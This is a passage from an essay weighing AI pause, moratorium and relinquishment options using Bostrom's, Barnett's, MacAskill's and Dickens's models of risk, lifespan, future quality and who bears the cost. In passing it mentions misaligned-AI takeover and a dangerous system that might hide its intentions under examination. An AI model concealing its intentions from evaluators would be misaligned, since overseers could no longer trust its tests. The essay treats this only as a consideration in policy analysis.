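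The best policy is to launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they don't. In one scenario where the system already exists, the average wait is 1.4 years if the system's true initial risk was 1% and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Testing lengthens the overall average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years in that scenario, but shortens it from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another where safety work goes faster.

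This is a kind of conditional moratorium, since its end depends on evidence, but the condition is very lenient. Even with the tests, the average risk at launch in the first scenario is about 21%. Someone judging by long-run survival would want to keep waiting until the risk was closer to 1%. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### Barnett's break-even

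Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has made the case for people alive today with much simpler arithmetic. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of humanity. If superintelligence would have saved them, delaying it by a year would lose as many lives, on average, as a 0.75% chance of killing everyone. A pause is then worthwhile only if each year of it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points.

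This figure assumes that superintelligence would eventually prevent nearly all deaths. If it prevented half of them, the bar would be about 0.37 points. A slow rollout of new treatments would change the figure less than one might expect, because delaying the launch by a year would still delay the whole rollout by a year. The figure also assumes that the launch succeeds. If there is a 20% chance that it kills everyone, the expected number of lives lost to a year's delay falls by 20%, and the bar drops to 0.6 points.

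The break-even calculation also counts an 85-year-old's death from cancer as equal to a child's death in a catastrophe. That is reasonable if both could otherwise have lived for centuries, but much less reasonable if the 85-year-old would have gained only a few years. The calculation also gives no weight to anyone born later.

In the shared example, the first year of safety work lowers the risk by 1.9 points, well above the threshold. Later years lower it by less, and the yearly reduction falls to 0.75 points after almost ten years, when the risk reaches 7.5%. This wait is far longer than Bostrom's four months, although both calculations count only people already alive.

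Most of the gap comes from the death rate. Bostrom's model uses 2.5% a year, which would mean more than 200 million deaths annually, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The model assumes that people are equally likely to die at any age, so an average of 40 remaining years means that one person in 40 dies each year. Actual death rates are low for most of life and rise steeply in old age, so most people now alive will die decades from now. The model has 22% of people now alive dying within ten years, but at current rates about 8% would.

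This simplification matters a lot for short waits. In Bostrom's model, a ten-year wait lowers the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 80% to 72%. With realistic death rates, the same wait raises it to about 85%. On the shared numbers, the best wait for people alive today is closer to ten years than to four months. A two-year pause is better for them than no slowdown, but the thirty-year moratorium is still worse than no slowdown, because more than a fifth of them would die before it ended.

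On this view, whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the risk. A ten-year pause that halved a 2% risk would lower it by one percentage point while about 8% of people alive today died, so it would not be worthwhile. A well-timed two-year pause that halved a 20% risk would lower it by ten points while about 1.5% died. Barnett opposes a pause largely because he thinks the risk is low and doubts that stopping would reduce it much, so someone with the same values could support a pause after reading different evidence.

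Barnett also argues that a government that blocks medical progress harms the patients who die as a result, much as a gunman would by stopping a surgeon from operating. A critic replied that the disease kills them, and that slowing research is only a failure to help. The break-even figure doesn't account for this distinction. People who think causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them could reject the figure as too high or too low, depending on whether they think the pause or the launch causes deaths.

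### What people want besides a long life

Some readers took Bostrom's 97% threshold to mean that humanity should accept near-certain death for a small chance of very long lives. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable. The first model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, and it leaves out who gains, who loses, and the diminishing value of extra years.

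This is a fair reply, and the 97% figure applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching, which nobody faces. But very large gambles can still be optimal under the later models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best time to launch in the model with diminishing returns is after 4.4 years, when the risk is still 48%.

Another critic focused on a footnote in which Bostrom treats the launch risk as the expected share of humanity that dies. By that measure, a 20% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to certainly killing one person in five, about 1.6 billion people, so that the others can live for centuries. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous. Bostrom answered that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match, and that random killing would leave some people with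 everything and others with nothing. However, anyone who cares whether humanity continues has a reason to think the gamble is worse in at least one respect, because it could leave nobody alive, while killing one person in five would leave billions.

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks Bostrom's whole analysis misdescribes what people want. If you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects that most would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He regards overriding people on this scale as unacceptable paternalism, though a defender of the model could say that they are confused about their own interests. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

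Bostrom discusses people's concern for others. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, but they might prefer an earlier one for her sake. He thinks such concerns roughly cancel out. This may be right for relatives who are all alive today, but as Haggstrom points out, the model leaves out the wish for one's grandchildren to have children of their own, or for humanity to go on.

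How much people care about future generations is open to dispute. Barnett argues that people show little concern for the distant future in how they behave: they spend their money on themselves and their families, and they are having fewer children. Critics respond that governments plan for climate change decades ahead and expect nuclear waste to stay contained for centuries. Bostrom replies that governments spend far more on their present citizens, and may even leave later generations worse off by running up debts. The evidence suggests that most people care much more about the living than about distant generations. But the model requires that they care nothing about whether humanity survives, and the evidence doesn't suggest that.

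Bostrom deliberately left future generations out, and said so. Haggstrom calls this a "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation while policymakers took it seriously. Bostrom has said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as his own view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, like a party in a parliament, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also writes that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could backfire.

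The charge of concealment seems too harsh, since the paper's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, states its limited scope. But the surgery analogy is easy to quote without that limit, and it leaves out an important difference. A patient who dies in surgery usually leaves a family behind, whereas a failed launch would kill the family too.

Even a modest concern for the future lengthens the wait that people alive today could accept. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to improve humanity's chances of lasting, then in the shared example they could accept a wait of about ten and a half years instead of four months, even with Bostrom's high death rate. The launch risk would fall to 7%, and they could still expect to live about a thousand years on average.

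## Flourishing: time to prepare, and the cost of never building

In the models so far, a launch succeeds if people survive it. On the flourishing standard, survival is only part of success. After a safe launch, people could use superintelligence to build a free and generous society, or a few could use it to rule the rest permanently. A pause might change the relative odds of these two futures as well as the odds of extinction.

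The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, combines the two in a single product:

expected value of the future = chance of survival × quality of the future given survival

Survival here means getting through this century without extinction, a takeover by misaligned AI or some other near-total loss of value. Quality is a percentage of the value of the best feasible future, which MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse define as what humanity would achieve if things went better than in 99.99% of possible cases.

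MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving, but that if it survives, it should expect to achieve less than 10% of the best feasible value. Using 80% and 10%, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible. Raising the chance of survival to 90% would bring this to 9%, while doubling the value achieved if humanity survives to 20% would bring it to 16%. Guaranteeing survival would raise it only to 10%, the same as increasing the value achieved if humanity survives from 10% to 12.5%.

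All of this depends on the low figure for quality. MacAskill suggests that people asked to picture a utopia might describe a society like ours without its most glaring flaws and with plenty of what they already want. He thinks such a society could still fall far short of the best. One reason is that the value of a future may be the product of many factors, so doing badly on any one of them would greatly reduce the total. If there were ten factors and people got each 80% right, they would achieve about 11% of the possible value.

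Someone who thinks peace, freedom and plenty are enough to make a future nearly as good as possible might put quality at 90%. Ten more points of survival would then be worth slightly more than ten more points of quality. MacAskill also concedes that quality may be much harder to improve than survival, so he ranks the two kinds of work only "in the same ballpark".

The shared example already has an 80% chance of survival if AI is launched today, so the 10% figure can be added to it directly:

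| Option | Chance of long-run survival | Expected value if quality stays at 10% | Quality at which it ties with no slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 80.0% | 8.0% | 10% |
| Pacing | 80.9% | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| Pause of two years | 83.5% | 8.4% | 9.6% |
| Moratorium of thirty years | 96.1% | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The last column shows how small a loss of quality would cancel the benefit of a short pause. If two years of delay lowered quality from 10% to 9.5%, perhaps because a less scrupulous government took the lead, humanity would do better without the pause. If the delay instead raised quality to 11%, the expected value would rise to 9.2%, mostly because of the better future rather than the lower risk of extinction.

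Quality can also change how long it is worth waiting. On survival alone, the best wait was thirty years, because by then further safety work no longer offset a background risk of 0.1% a year. If each year of waiting also raised quality by a thousandth of its current value, from 10% to 10.01% in the first year, that gain alone would offset the background risk, and waiting would remain worthwhile for as long as the improvement continued. So the best length of wait depends greatly on whether people would use the time to make the future better.

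### One delay for many problems

In *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* (2026), the essayist Michael Dickens lists dangers that would remain even if developers could make a superintelligence do exactly what they intended. People could misuse it or use it to stage a coup. Power could gradually concentrate among a few people or pass out of human control altogether. Conflicts could cause suffering on an enormous scale, and most people could permanently lose their work. Society could also build its moral mistakes into the system, including neglect of animals and AI systems.

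Any one of these could ruin the future even if people solved all the others, so Dickens sees limited promise in working on them one at a time. A measure that helps a little with every problem can be worth more than one that helps a lot with a single problem. Suppose there are eight such problems, people have an 80% chance of solving each in time, and failure on any one is fatal to a good future. The chance of solving all eight is then 17%. Completely solving one would raise this to 21%, while a delay that improved the odds on each to 90% would raise it to 43%. The contrast is smaller if the problems are related, since a society that can prevent coups can probably prevent a good deal of misuse as well.

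Dickens admits that a worldwide pause would be difficult to achieve, but expects it to be easier than solving all these problems in a few years without one. In an earlier essay, *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025), he writes that AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment but mostly ignore the other problems, apart from a weak effort by Anthropic on a few of them. Even people who trust the companies on alignment therefore have a reason to want more time.

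Dickens objects to the alternative of launching an aligned superintelligence and sorting out the remaining questions afterwards with its help. He argues that this would work only if the system's goals could still change, because if its values are fixed at launch, people must settle the moral questions beforehand. But if the system is corrigible, meaning it obeys its operators and lets them change its goals, the operators could use it to seize power. If everyone has access to a corrigible system, so do people who want to do great harm.

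MacAskill's organisation, Forethought, takes a similar view of delay but puts less emphasis on a halt. Its *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) includes slowing the intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly improve their successors, among the ways to keep humanity's options open. A slowdown would postpone many pivotal decisions at once and give people and institutions more time for each. According to the essay, rivalry between the United States and China is likely to make this hard. But it also suggests that the leaders of both countries would dislike an economy that doubled every six months, since the upheaval could cost them their positions.

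### Leaving the work to AI

In the discussion of Dickens's 2025 essay, one reader replied that if people can solve these problems, AI systems with human-level abilities can too. The reader added that a superintelligence would almost by definition be better at philosophy than anyone alive today.

Dickens has three worries about relying on AI to do philosophy. First, training a system requires some way to judge its answers, and while experts can tell Kant's work from an undergraduate's, they can't agree on whether Kant is better than Hume. Second, people may not act on a correct answer. Dickens says nearly all moral philosophers think factory farming is wrong, yet it continues. Third, AI will probably become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, so by default superintelligence would arrive before the philosophical work was done.

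The last worry is the most serious, because it could be right even if AI eventually became an excellent philosopher. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, likewise argue that people cannot always leave such challenges to future AI systems. But if the problem is timing, the natural remedy is to pause partway. Developers would build systems about as capable as people, then stop and use them to work on everything else before going further. This resembles Bostrom's advice to hurry to a capable system and then slow down, but this pause would be meant to prepare society as well as to make the system safe.

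Dickens sees two weaknesses in this plan. It requires the human-level systems to be safe and hard to misuse already, and governments to stop before the intelligence explosion carries them past the stopping point. Governments would have to prepare for that well in advance. Another participant in the 2026 discussion, who also works on these problems, would put more weight on pausing once AI can speed up that work, and on keeping power dispersed during the pause. Others want to pause now, either instead of pausing later or in addition to it.

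MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, proposes a one-month pause of this kind. Once a panel of experts confirmed that AI had passed an agreed threshold, the United States would stop frontier development and hold an international convention on how to govern what came next. MacAskill wants the threshold to come late enough that delegates have advanced AI to help them deliberate, but before the worst risks. A month could be enough to agree on who makes which decisions, but it is far too short to resolve a disagreement about ethics.

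### Values that people can still change

Another critic of Dickens's argument proposes an alternative to both fixed values and obedience. Developers could build a superintelligence that refuses to help anyone seize power but accepts changes to its values through a legitimate process that requires many parties to agree. Society could then correct its mistakes over time, and no small group could take over. The critic still favours a pause, but thinks such a system could make one unnecessary for this purpose.

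Many constitutions work this way, allowing amendments but making them too difficult for one faction to pass alone. Dickens replies that the rule against power grabs would itself be a fixed value, and that nobody yet knows how to write such a rule precisely. A slightly wrong rule could permanently bind humanity to a mediocre future. This is a good reason to want time before launch, but the task is much smaller than answering every moral question. People would have to agree on a fair procedure for answering those questions later and make it very hard to subvert.

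Another reply in the same discussion treats nearly all of this as ordinary politics. On this view, a superintelligence that really does what somebody wants will protect animals, prevent unemployment or share out power to the extent that person would want it to on reflection, so the only remaining question is whose wishes it serves. Dickens largely accepts this reasoning but draws a gloomier conclusion, because the people who win a struggle for absolute power are likely to be those who most wanted it.

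In that case, a pause helps only if it makes the struggle fairer. It could do that by giving legislatures and weaker countries time to claim a share in the decision, but it could also make the struggle less fair. One way of slowing down that Forethought suggests is for one country or coalition to build a comfortable lead, but it warns that this might create a single, extremely powerful body. A pause that left one government in charge of all the advanced chips might improve safety while making it more likely that the eventual launch served only that government.

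### Whether time improves anyone's values

Dickens raises a more basic doubt about his own proposal. Most people care little about the welfare of AI systems or wild animals, and thirty more years might not change that. An aligned superintelligence might handle these problems better than people would, even if nobody had directed it to them. He adds that three centuries of work have made depressingly little progress on some philosophical questions.

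Values can also get worse. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, criticises Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* for assuming that a civilisation delayed by a million years would be as valuable as one that started now. Barnett argues that people who think human values are fragile enough for AI developers to miss them should also expect those values to drift as culture and biology change over long periods. This is a weak objection to a two-year pause but a fairly strong one to a delay of thousands of years.

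Some of the work people would do during a pause has a definite end. Forethought suggests, for example, requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to assist in coups, securing systems so that even senior executives have limited access to them, and buying military AI from several suppliers. Governments could plausibly adopt such rules within a few years without needing better values, since most people already oppose coups. Overcoming moral error has no definite end, and nobody could certify that humanity had done it.

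MacAskill calls the goal of preparation "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral outlooks can thrive, many futures remain open, and people make major decisions by careful reflection. Reaching it doesn't require knowing which future is best. It would be a far more achievable condition for ending a moratorium than solving ethics, though governments would still argue about whether they had met it.

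On the flourishing standard, the case for a pause of a few years is fairly good if governments have a list of rules to write and use the time to write them. The case for a pause of several decades depends more on hope. In the shared example, a thirty-year moratorium beats an immediate launch even if quality stays the same, but that is because it makes extinction less likely.

### Survival without superintelligence

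Up to this point, every option apart from permanent relinquishment has ended in a launch. Never launching would avoid the risk altogether, yet Bostrom, in his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses a definition of existential catastrophe that can apply to a world where nobody is killed. He distinguishes four classes:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out prematurely.
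- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later destroys them.

Permanent stagnation includes both collapses from which civilisation never recovers and plateaus, where progress levels off far below what was possible. Relinquishment could lead to a plateau. People might live in peace for a million years with medicine somewhat better than today's, and their history would still count as an existential catastrophe because so much of what was possible never happened.

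The size of this loss depends on how value grows with a civilisation's capabilities, so calling it a catastrophe doesn't show that it is large. If two thriving planets are twice as good as one, a humanity that stays on Earth forgoes nearly all the possible value, since Bostrom's 2003 calculation covered ten trillion stars. If value levels off once everybody has a rich and varied life, a modest civilisation could get close to the maximum. Barnett finds the first assumption unconvincing, and many people who have never thought about distant galaxies probably would too.

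The shared example gives a rough test. If background risk shrinks by 2% a year, humanity has about a 95% chance of lasting without superintelligence. Relinquishment then ties with launching today if a future without superintelligence has a quality of 8.4%, and roughly ties with the thirty-year moratorium if that quality is 10%. Giving up superintelligence would therefore be about as good as waiting for it if life without it were about as good as the future people would probably build with it.

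That bar is lower than it first appears, because MacAskill's 10% is an average over the futures people might build with superintelligence, including very disappointing ones. The more pessimistic someone is about those futures, the less they expect to lose by forgoing them. Someone who expects superintelligence to lead to worldwide tyranny has a reason to prefer never building it, even if the alternative is a rather dull plateau.

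### Joy's case for going without

Bill Joy's essay for *Wired* (2000) is still the best-known defence of relinquishment, which means limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would produce things that could copy themselves, so that a single accident or attack could spread without limit. He thought shields against them would be unachievable or just as dangerous, so he saw relinquishment as the only realistic alternative.

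Joy does not think this would ruin the future. He argues that people's material needs are limited and that economic growth has not made people straightforwardly happy. He borrows the French writer Jacques Attali's idea that societies have pursued several utopias: eternity, liberty, equality and fraternity. Near-immortality through machines belongs to eternity. Joy prefers fraternity, in which each person's happiness depends on the happiness of others, and which does not require superintelligence.

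Joy also does not want to end progress in general. He thinks rice engineered to contain vitamin A is probably good if people develop it carefully, and he recalls how much his diabetic grandfather benefited from better treatments. Applied to AI, relinquishment would leave people with today's systems, ordinary medical research and whatever else they could discover without breaking the ban.

The argument about needs is more convincing for possessions than for health. A family may well have enough things, but it is harder to believe that parents have enough when their child has leukaemia. Joy would have to answer that medicine can advance by other means, though it is unclear how fast. One participant in the 2023 debate on Barnett's essay guessed that a world without ageing might be 50 to 100 years away with superintelligence and more than 1,000 years away without it. Others would put the figures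 much closer together, but if AI becomes the source of most new technology, giving up AI will slow many fields at once.

Humanity could still reach the same level of flourishing without superintelligence, but more slowly. If that took a thousand years and humanity then flourished for a billion, it would have lost a millionth of its future. Relinquishment would then be a long delay rather than permanent stagnation. But humanity would have to survive those thousand years. Its chance of doing so would be about 37% at a constant background risk of 0.1% a year, but about 95% if the risk shrank as in the example above.

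Joy also cited biological weapons as a precedent. The United States gave them up on its own, reasoning that they would be costly to create but easy for others to copy, and an international convention banned them in 1972. The precedent is less reassuring than he suggests, because the Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for the next two decades. Joy accepts that commercial technologies would be harder to police than weapons, and that people would resist the loss of privacy. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply published within weeks of his essay, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic.

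### "Never" and "not for a century"

Nearly everyone alive today would die before a century-long ban ended, so for them it would be almost the same as a permanent one. Someone with a person-affecting view can therefore treat both as relinquishment.

On the impersonal view, a century's delay would lose a negligible part of a billion-year future, whereas a permanent ban could forfeit almost all of that future's value if nothing else could take the place of superintelligence. During the century, a background risk of 0.1% a year would give humanity about a 10% chance of dying out before launch. Even so, in the shared example humanity would have about a 90% chance of lasting if it waited, compared with 80% if it launched superintelligence today.

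Someone who says "never" may mean only that nobody alive today should build superintelligence. No generation can guarantee that its descendants will keep a ban, and those descendants may have much better reasons than ours for keeping or lifting it. Relinquishment is therefore less drastic in practice than it sounds. It becomes a true plateau only if later generations lose the choice, for example under a regime that nobody can remove or in a culture that has stopped considering the question.

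### How a temporary ban could last

A pause that its supporters mean to be short could also become permanent. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* lists this among the ways Bostrom thinks a pause could backfire. Barnett examined the danger at length in 2023, several years before he made the break-even case for people alive today. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions with no fixed end date that held back advanced AI for more than ten years.

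Barnett describes three ways that AI might never be built. Governments could ban it outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could extend a temporary ban. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany began a three-month nuclear moratorium, which became part of a complete phase-out. Or they could regulate AI so strictly that nobody can build it, as Barnett thinks happened to nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has been roughly flat since 1990.

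Short moratoriums do sometimes end. Scientists lifted their 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research once they had agreed on safety rules, and Barnett says the US government soon lifted its 2014 moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous. The German case is also less of an accident than it looks, because the moratorium returned the country to a nuclear phase-out that an earlier government had legislated and many voters had wanted for years. A temporary ban seems most likely to become permanent where a large group already wanted that. AI may well be such a case, since Barnett expects people who fear for their jobs or dislike change to join those who worry about extinction.

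The American case can be read more hopefully. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of the 2023 debate, supporters of regulation point out that when it fails, it tends to prevent good things along with bad ones. Alexander's example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, founded in 1975, which he says presided over no major accidents and almost no new plants. Both claims are overstated, since a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979 and utilities finished many plants they had already begun. But on the survival standard, a regulator that is much too strict is still better than one that is much too lax.

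A pause on AI could be especially hard to lift for two reasons. First, Barnett knows of no way to prove that an advanced system is safe, because a dangerous one might hide its intentions under close examination. If the law demands proof, he doubts that developers could supply it within decades, or perhaps even centuries. Second, computing power would keep accumulating during a pause, so lifting it could release several years of progress almost overnight. Governments that foresaw this jump might keep extending the pause, which would make the eventual jump larger.

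A pause does more harm than good if it is too likely to become permanent. In the shared example, if a permanent ban were worth nothing, a 4% chance of the two-year pause becoming permanent would cancel everything it gains. For the thirty-year moratorium, it would take a 17% chance. If a world without superintelligence were worth half as much as an immediate launch, the threshold for the two-year pause would rise to about 8%.

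Barnett's range of 10% to 50% does not settle the matter, because it is for delays of more than ten years, not permanent ones. On the shared numbers, a pause planned for two years would do more good if it lasted thirty years than if it ended on time. Launching at once would have been better only if the pause lasted more than about 220 years. The relevant risk on this standard is therefore the much smaller chance that a ban lasts for centuries, or that enforcing it damages the future in some other way.

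Barnett is particularly worried about enforcement. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even a ban that raised hardware prices by 1,000% might delay AI by only about a decade. Better algorithms would shorten the delay further. One estimate for computer vision found that the computation needed for a given result halved roughly every nine months. If AI in general followed both trends, the delay would be only about two years. To extend it, governments in every country would have to suppress research as well as hardware. Barnett thinks doing this for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state.

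Such a regime could still influence people after it fell. Barnett notes that people in the former East Germany still vote differently from those in the west, decades after reunification. He also imagines people coming to see technological stasis as natural until some other disaster ends human history, though he does not find this particularly plausible.

One critic answered that states would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule to maintain it. Barnett replied that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, so the danger is not far-fetched. That figure shows that national tyrannies are common, but no single regime has ever ruled every country. *Deconfusing pauses* takes a middle position, arguing that a permanent moratorium would need an international body much more powerful than any today, and that states would lose some sovereignty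 to it, but that a body with authority over one narrow field need not be totalitarian.

Barnett's two worries also partly offset each other. If a ban can't hold without a police state, it will probably fail within a few decades in a world that refuses to build one, rather than become permanent. The danger is a world willing to do whatever enforcement takes. By the earlier arithmetic, a thirty-year moratorium with a 17% chance of ending in a lasting and worthless tyranny would be no better than launching today.

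Lawmakers can make the ban less likely to become permanent by giving it an expiry date. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison that every law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

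An expiry date can't stop people from renewing a ban they want to keep. If each twenty-year term had a 90% chance of renewal, the ban would last 200 years on average; with a 50% chance, it would average 40. But with an expiry date, a deadlock among legislators would end the ban instead of prolonging it. That protects against stagnation, but it could also let developers launch a system that nobody had shown to be safe.

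## Who bears the cost: rich and poor, sick and healthy, old and young

A wait that suits the average person can be a bad one for many actual people, because their chances of dying during it differ so much. In rich countries a 55-year-old has roughly a 0.5% chance of dying within a year, and the chance doubles with about every eight years of age. The table puts these death rates into Bostrom's rule for people alive today, with the launch risk from the shared example:

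| Age today | Chance of dying within a year | Best wait before launch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | under 0.1% | 26 years |
| 40 | 0.1% | 15 years |
| 60 | 0.8% | 6 years |
| 70 | 1.8% | 1.7 years |
| 80 | 4.4% | none |

On these numbers, a two-year pause improves a 40-year-old's prospects but worsens an 80-year-old's. Serious illness has the same effect as old age. A patient with an even chance of dying within the year would do best with an immediate launch as long as the risk is below 87%.

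### Priority for the worst off

The calculations for people alive today counted a benefit the same whoever received it. Prioritarians hold instead that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so ten more healthy years count for more if they go to a destitute widow than to a banker. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch than a neutral count would, partly because the old and the sick have less time to wait for better odds.

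The other reason is that people with bad lives have less to lose and more to gain. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's remaining 40, and would make a comfortable person's life twice as good but a destitute person's ten times as good. If the only choice were between launching now and never, then under Bostrom's formula the comfortable person should accept a risk of up to 67%, and the destitute person up to 93%.

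Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for worse-off people, in addition to counting any difference in how much people benefit. A hundred dollars usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one, but Bostrom imagines a rich person who has run out of cash, needs a taxi, and would benefit just as much. A prioritarian would still rather give the money to the poor person.

In a population made up equally of 40-year-olds and 70-year-olds, the best wait is about five years if everyone counts the same, but about three and a half if benefits to the 70-year-olds count double. Bostrom notes a small effect in the opposite direction. Old people care about their grandchildren, so giving more weight to the interests of the old also gives a little more weight to the interests of the young.

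### Whose life counts as short

It isn't obvious that the old are worse off than the young. Bostrom considers four ways of counting the length of a life:

| What makes someone worse off | Who gets priority | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Few years remaining | the old | earlier |
| Few years already lived | the young | later |
| A short life in total | in rich countries, people around 80 | earlier |
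| Dying before a "full cup" of about 70 years | people under 70 | much later |

He argues against counting years already lived by describing a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic condition, which will kill each of them at 30. There is only one dose of a therapy that would let its recipient live to 50. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because they have lived fewer years so far. The two claims seem equal, and counting total years of life explains why, since both would live to 30 without the dose.

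When people are compared by the total years they can expect to live, those now around 80 are the worst off in rich countries. Children there can expect decades of medical progress, and centenarians have already lived longer than a newborn probably will. Since far more people are under 80 than over it, the young are better off on the whole by this measure and get less weight. In poor countries, many children die in infancy, which lowers a newborn's expected total, and Bostrom doesn't claim to know whether this outweighs the gains from medical progress.

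On the full-cup view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living well beyond 70 adds little. Superintelligence is then less valuable, because very long lives are much of what it offers. The view also gives priority to the young, who would lose most if a launch failed. Bostrom replies that people undervalue late life because it now tends to bring pain, loneliness and dependence, which successful rejuvenation would remove. Even now, old people value their lives more than others suppose. When researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their last year they would trade for excellent health, over two-thirds would part with no more than a month.

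This is a good reply to the claim that years after 70 are worth little. It doesn't refute the more moderate view that an 85-year-old's next decade can be very valuable and still be less urgent than a child's. Bostrom also ranks people by how they would fare without superintelligence, and a failed launch would change the ranking. A five-year-old killed by a failed launch would have had five years of life, far fewer than people who die of old age during a pause. A prioritarian who gives more weight to people whose lives actually turn out worse would therefore be more cautious than Bostrom.

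### Poor countries are young

Bostrom rejects the idea that people in poor countries should want a later launch than people in rich countries because poor countries have younger populations and the young can wait longer. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. He accepts that the gap is much smaller when one counts the years that living people have left, but says that people in rich countries still have more on average.

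It does reverse on his own rough method, which subtracts the median age from life expectancy at birth. He applies this to the world as a whole. IIASA's *Aging Demographic Data Sheet 2020* (2020), from a research institute in Austria, gives the figures to do the same by income group. In low-income countries, life expectancy is about 63 and the median age is 19, which leaves about 44 years. In high-income countries, the figures are 81 and 41, which leaves about 40.

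*Average Remaining Lifetimes Can Increase as Human Populations Age* (Sanderson and Scherbov, 2005), one of the two studies Bostrom cites on this point, can't settle it because it covers only Germany, Japan and the United States. It does confirm the figure for rich countries. In 2000 the median person in Japan was 41 and could expect to live 41 more years, and the median German was 40 and could expect 39. The subtraction probably understates the figure for poor countries, since life expectancy at birth includes infant deaths, and anyone who has reached 19 has already survived infancy.

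In Bostrom's formula, increasing remaining life from 40 to 44 years lengthens the best wait from about three months to 14 months. His argument that people with less time left have reason to want an earlier launch still applies to the poor within a country, who tend to die earlier than richer people of the same age, and to the sick everywhere. But it doesn't apply to citizens of poor countries as a group.

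### When a cure arrives

Bostrom's argument also assumes that the poor would benefit as soon as the rich. He mentions that citizens of the country leading AI development might gain more than others, but doesn't examine that possibility. Past medical advances suggest that such inequality matters a great deal.

Combination therapy for HIV became available in rich countries in late 1996. Seven years later, only about one in a hundred Africans who needed it had access. The price of a year's treatment had fallen from around $10,000 to below $300, but many countries still lacked the money and clinics to provide it. In September 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the lack of treatment a global health emergency and set a target of treating three million people in developing countries by the end of 2005. With only months to go, AIDS Alert International's *About 1 million people in developing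 countries now receive HIV medications* reported that treatment had reached about a third of the target. Jim Yong Kim, who led WHO's HIV work, still called the expansion "historically significant".

Brazil did much better by offering treatment to everyone. *Provision of antiretroviral therapy in resource-limited settings*, a review of evidence up to August 2003, found that HIV deaths there had halved since 1996 and that median survival had risen from 18 months to 58. So the delay elsewhere was not inevitable. Covid vaccines were also slow to reach poor countries. A year after the first vaccinations in December 2020, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

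To see how much such delays matter, take a patient in a poor country who has five more years to live on average. Superintelligence would find a cure that gives her thirty. The launch risk is 20% today and about 16% after a two-year pause, as in the shared example. Her life expectancy, in years, depends on how long the cure takes to reach her after launch:

| Years from launch to treatment | Launch now | Launch after a two-year pause | Never launch |
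|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 18.5 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| 13 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

If the cure reaches her at once, she has a very strong reason to oppose the pause. With a seven-year delay, like the one most Africans with HIV faced, the pause shortens her life expectancy by only one year. With a 13-year delay, she should be indifferent. With a 20-year delay, she would be better off if nobody ever built superintelligence, because a launch exposes her to a 20% risk of dying immediately for a treatment she will probably not live to receive. A thirty-year moratorium is about the same for her as never launching, which is good for her at the longest delay and bad for her otherwise.

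The size of the benefit matters too. If the cure came with rejuvenation and gave her 1,400 years, a pause would be better for her than launching now only if the delay exceeded 33 years. Someone who expects superintelligence to end ageing can therefore accept that poor countries will wait a long time for treatment and still think sick people there should want an early launch.

The table assumes that the delay starts at launch, as it would if patents and price negotiations caused it. But suppose the cause is instead that the sick and poor patient's district has no clinic or reliable electricity, and that building them will take seven years from today whatever happens to AI. If that work continues during a pause, the cure reaches her in year seven either way. The pause then doesn't delay her treatment, and it makes the launch safer, which raises her life expectancy from 8.9 years to 9.6. In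 this case she should support a pause, even though her interests seemed to count most strongly against one.

### Losing the frontier and losing its spread

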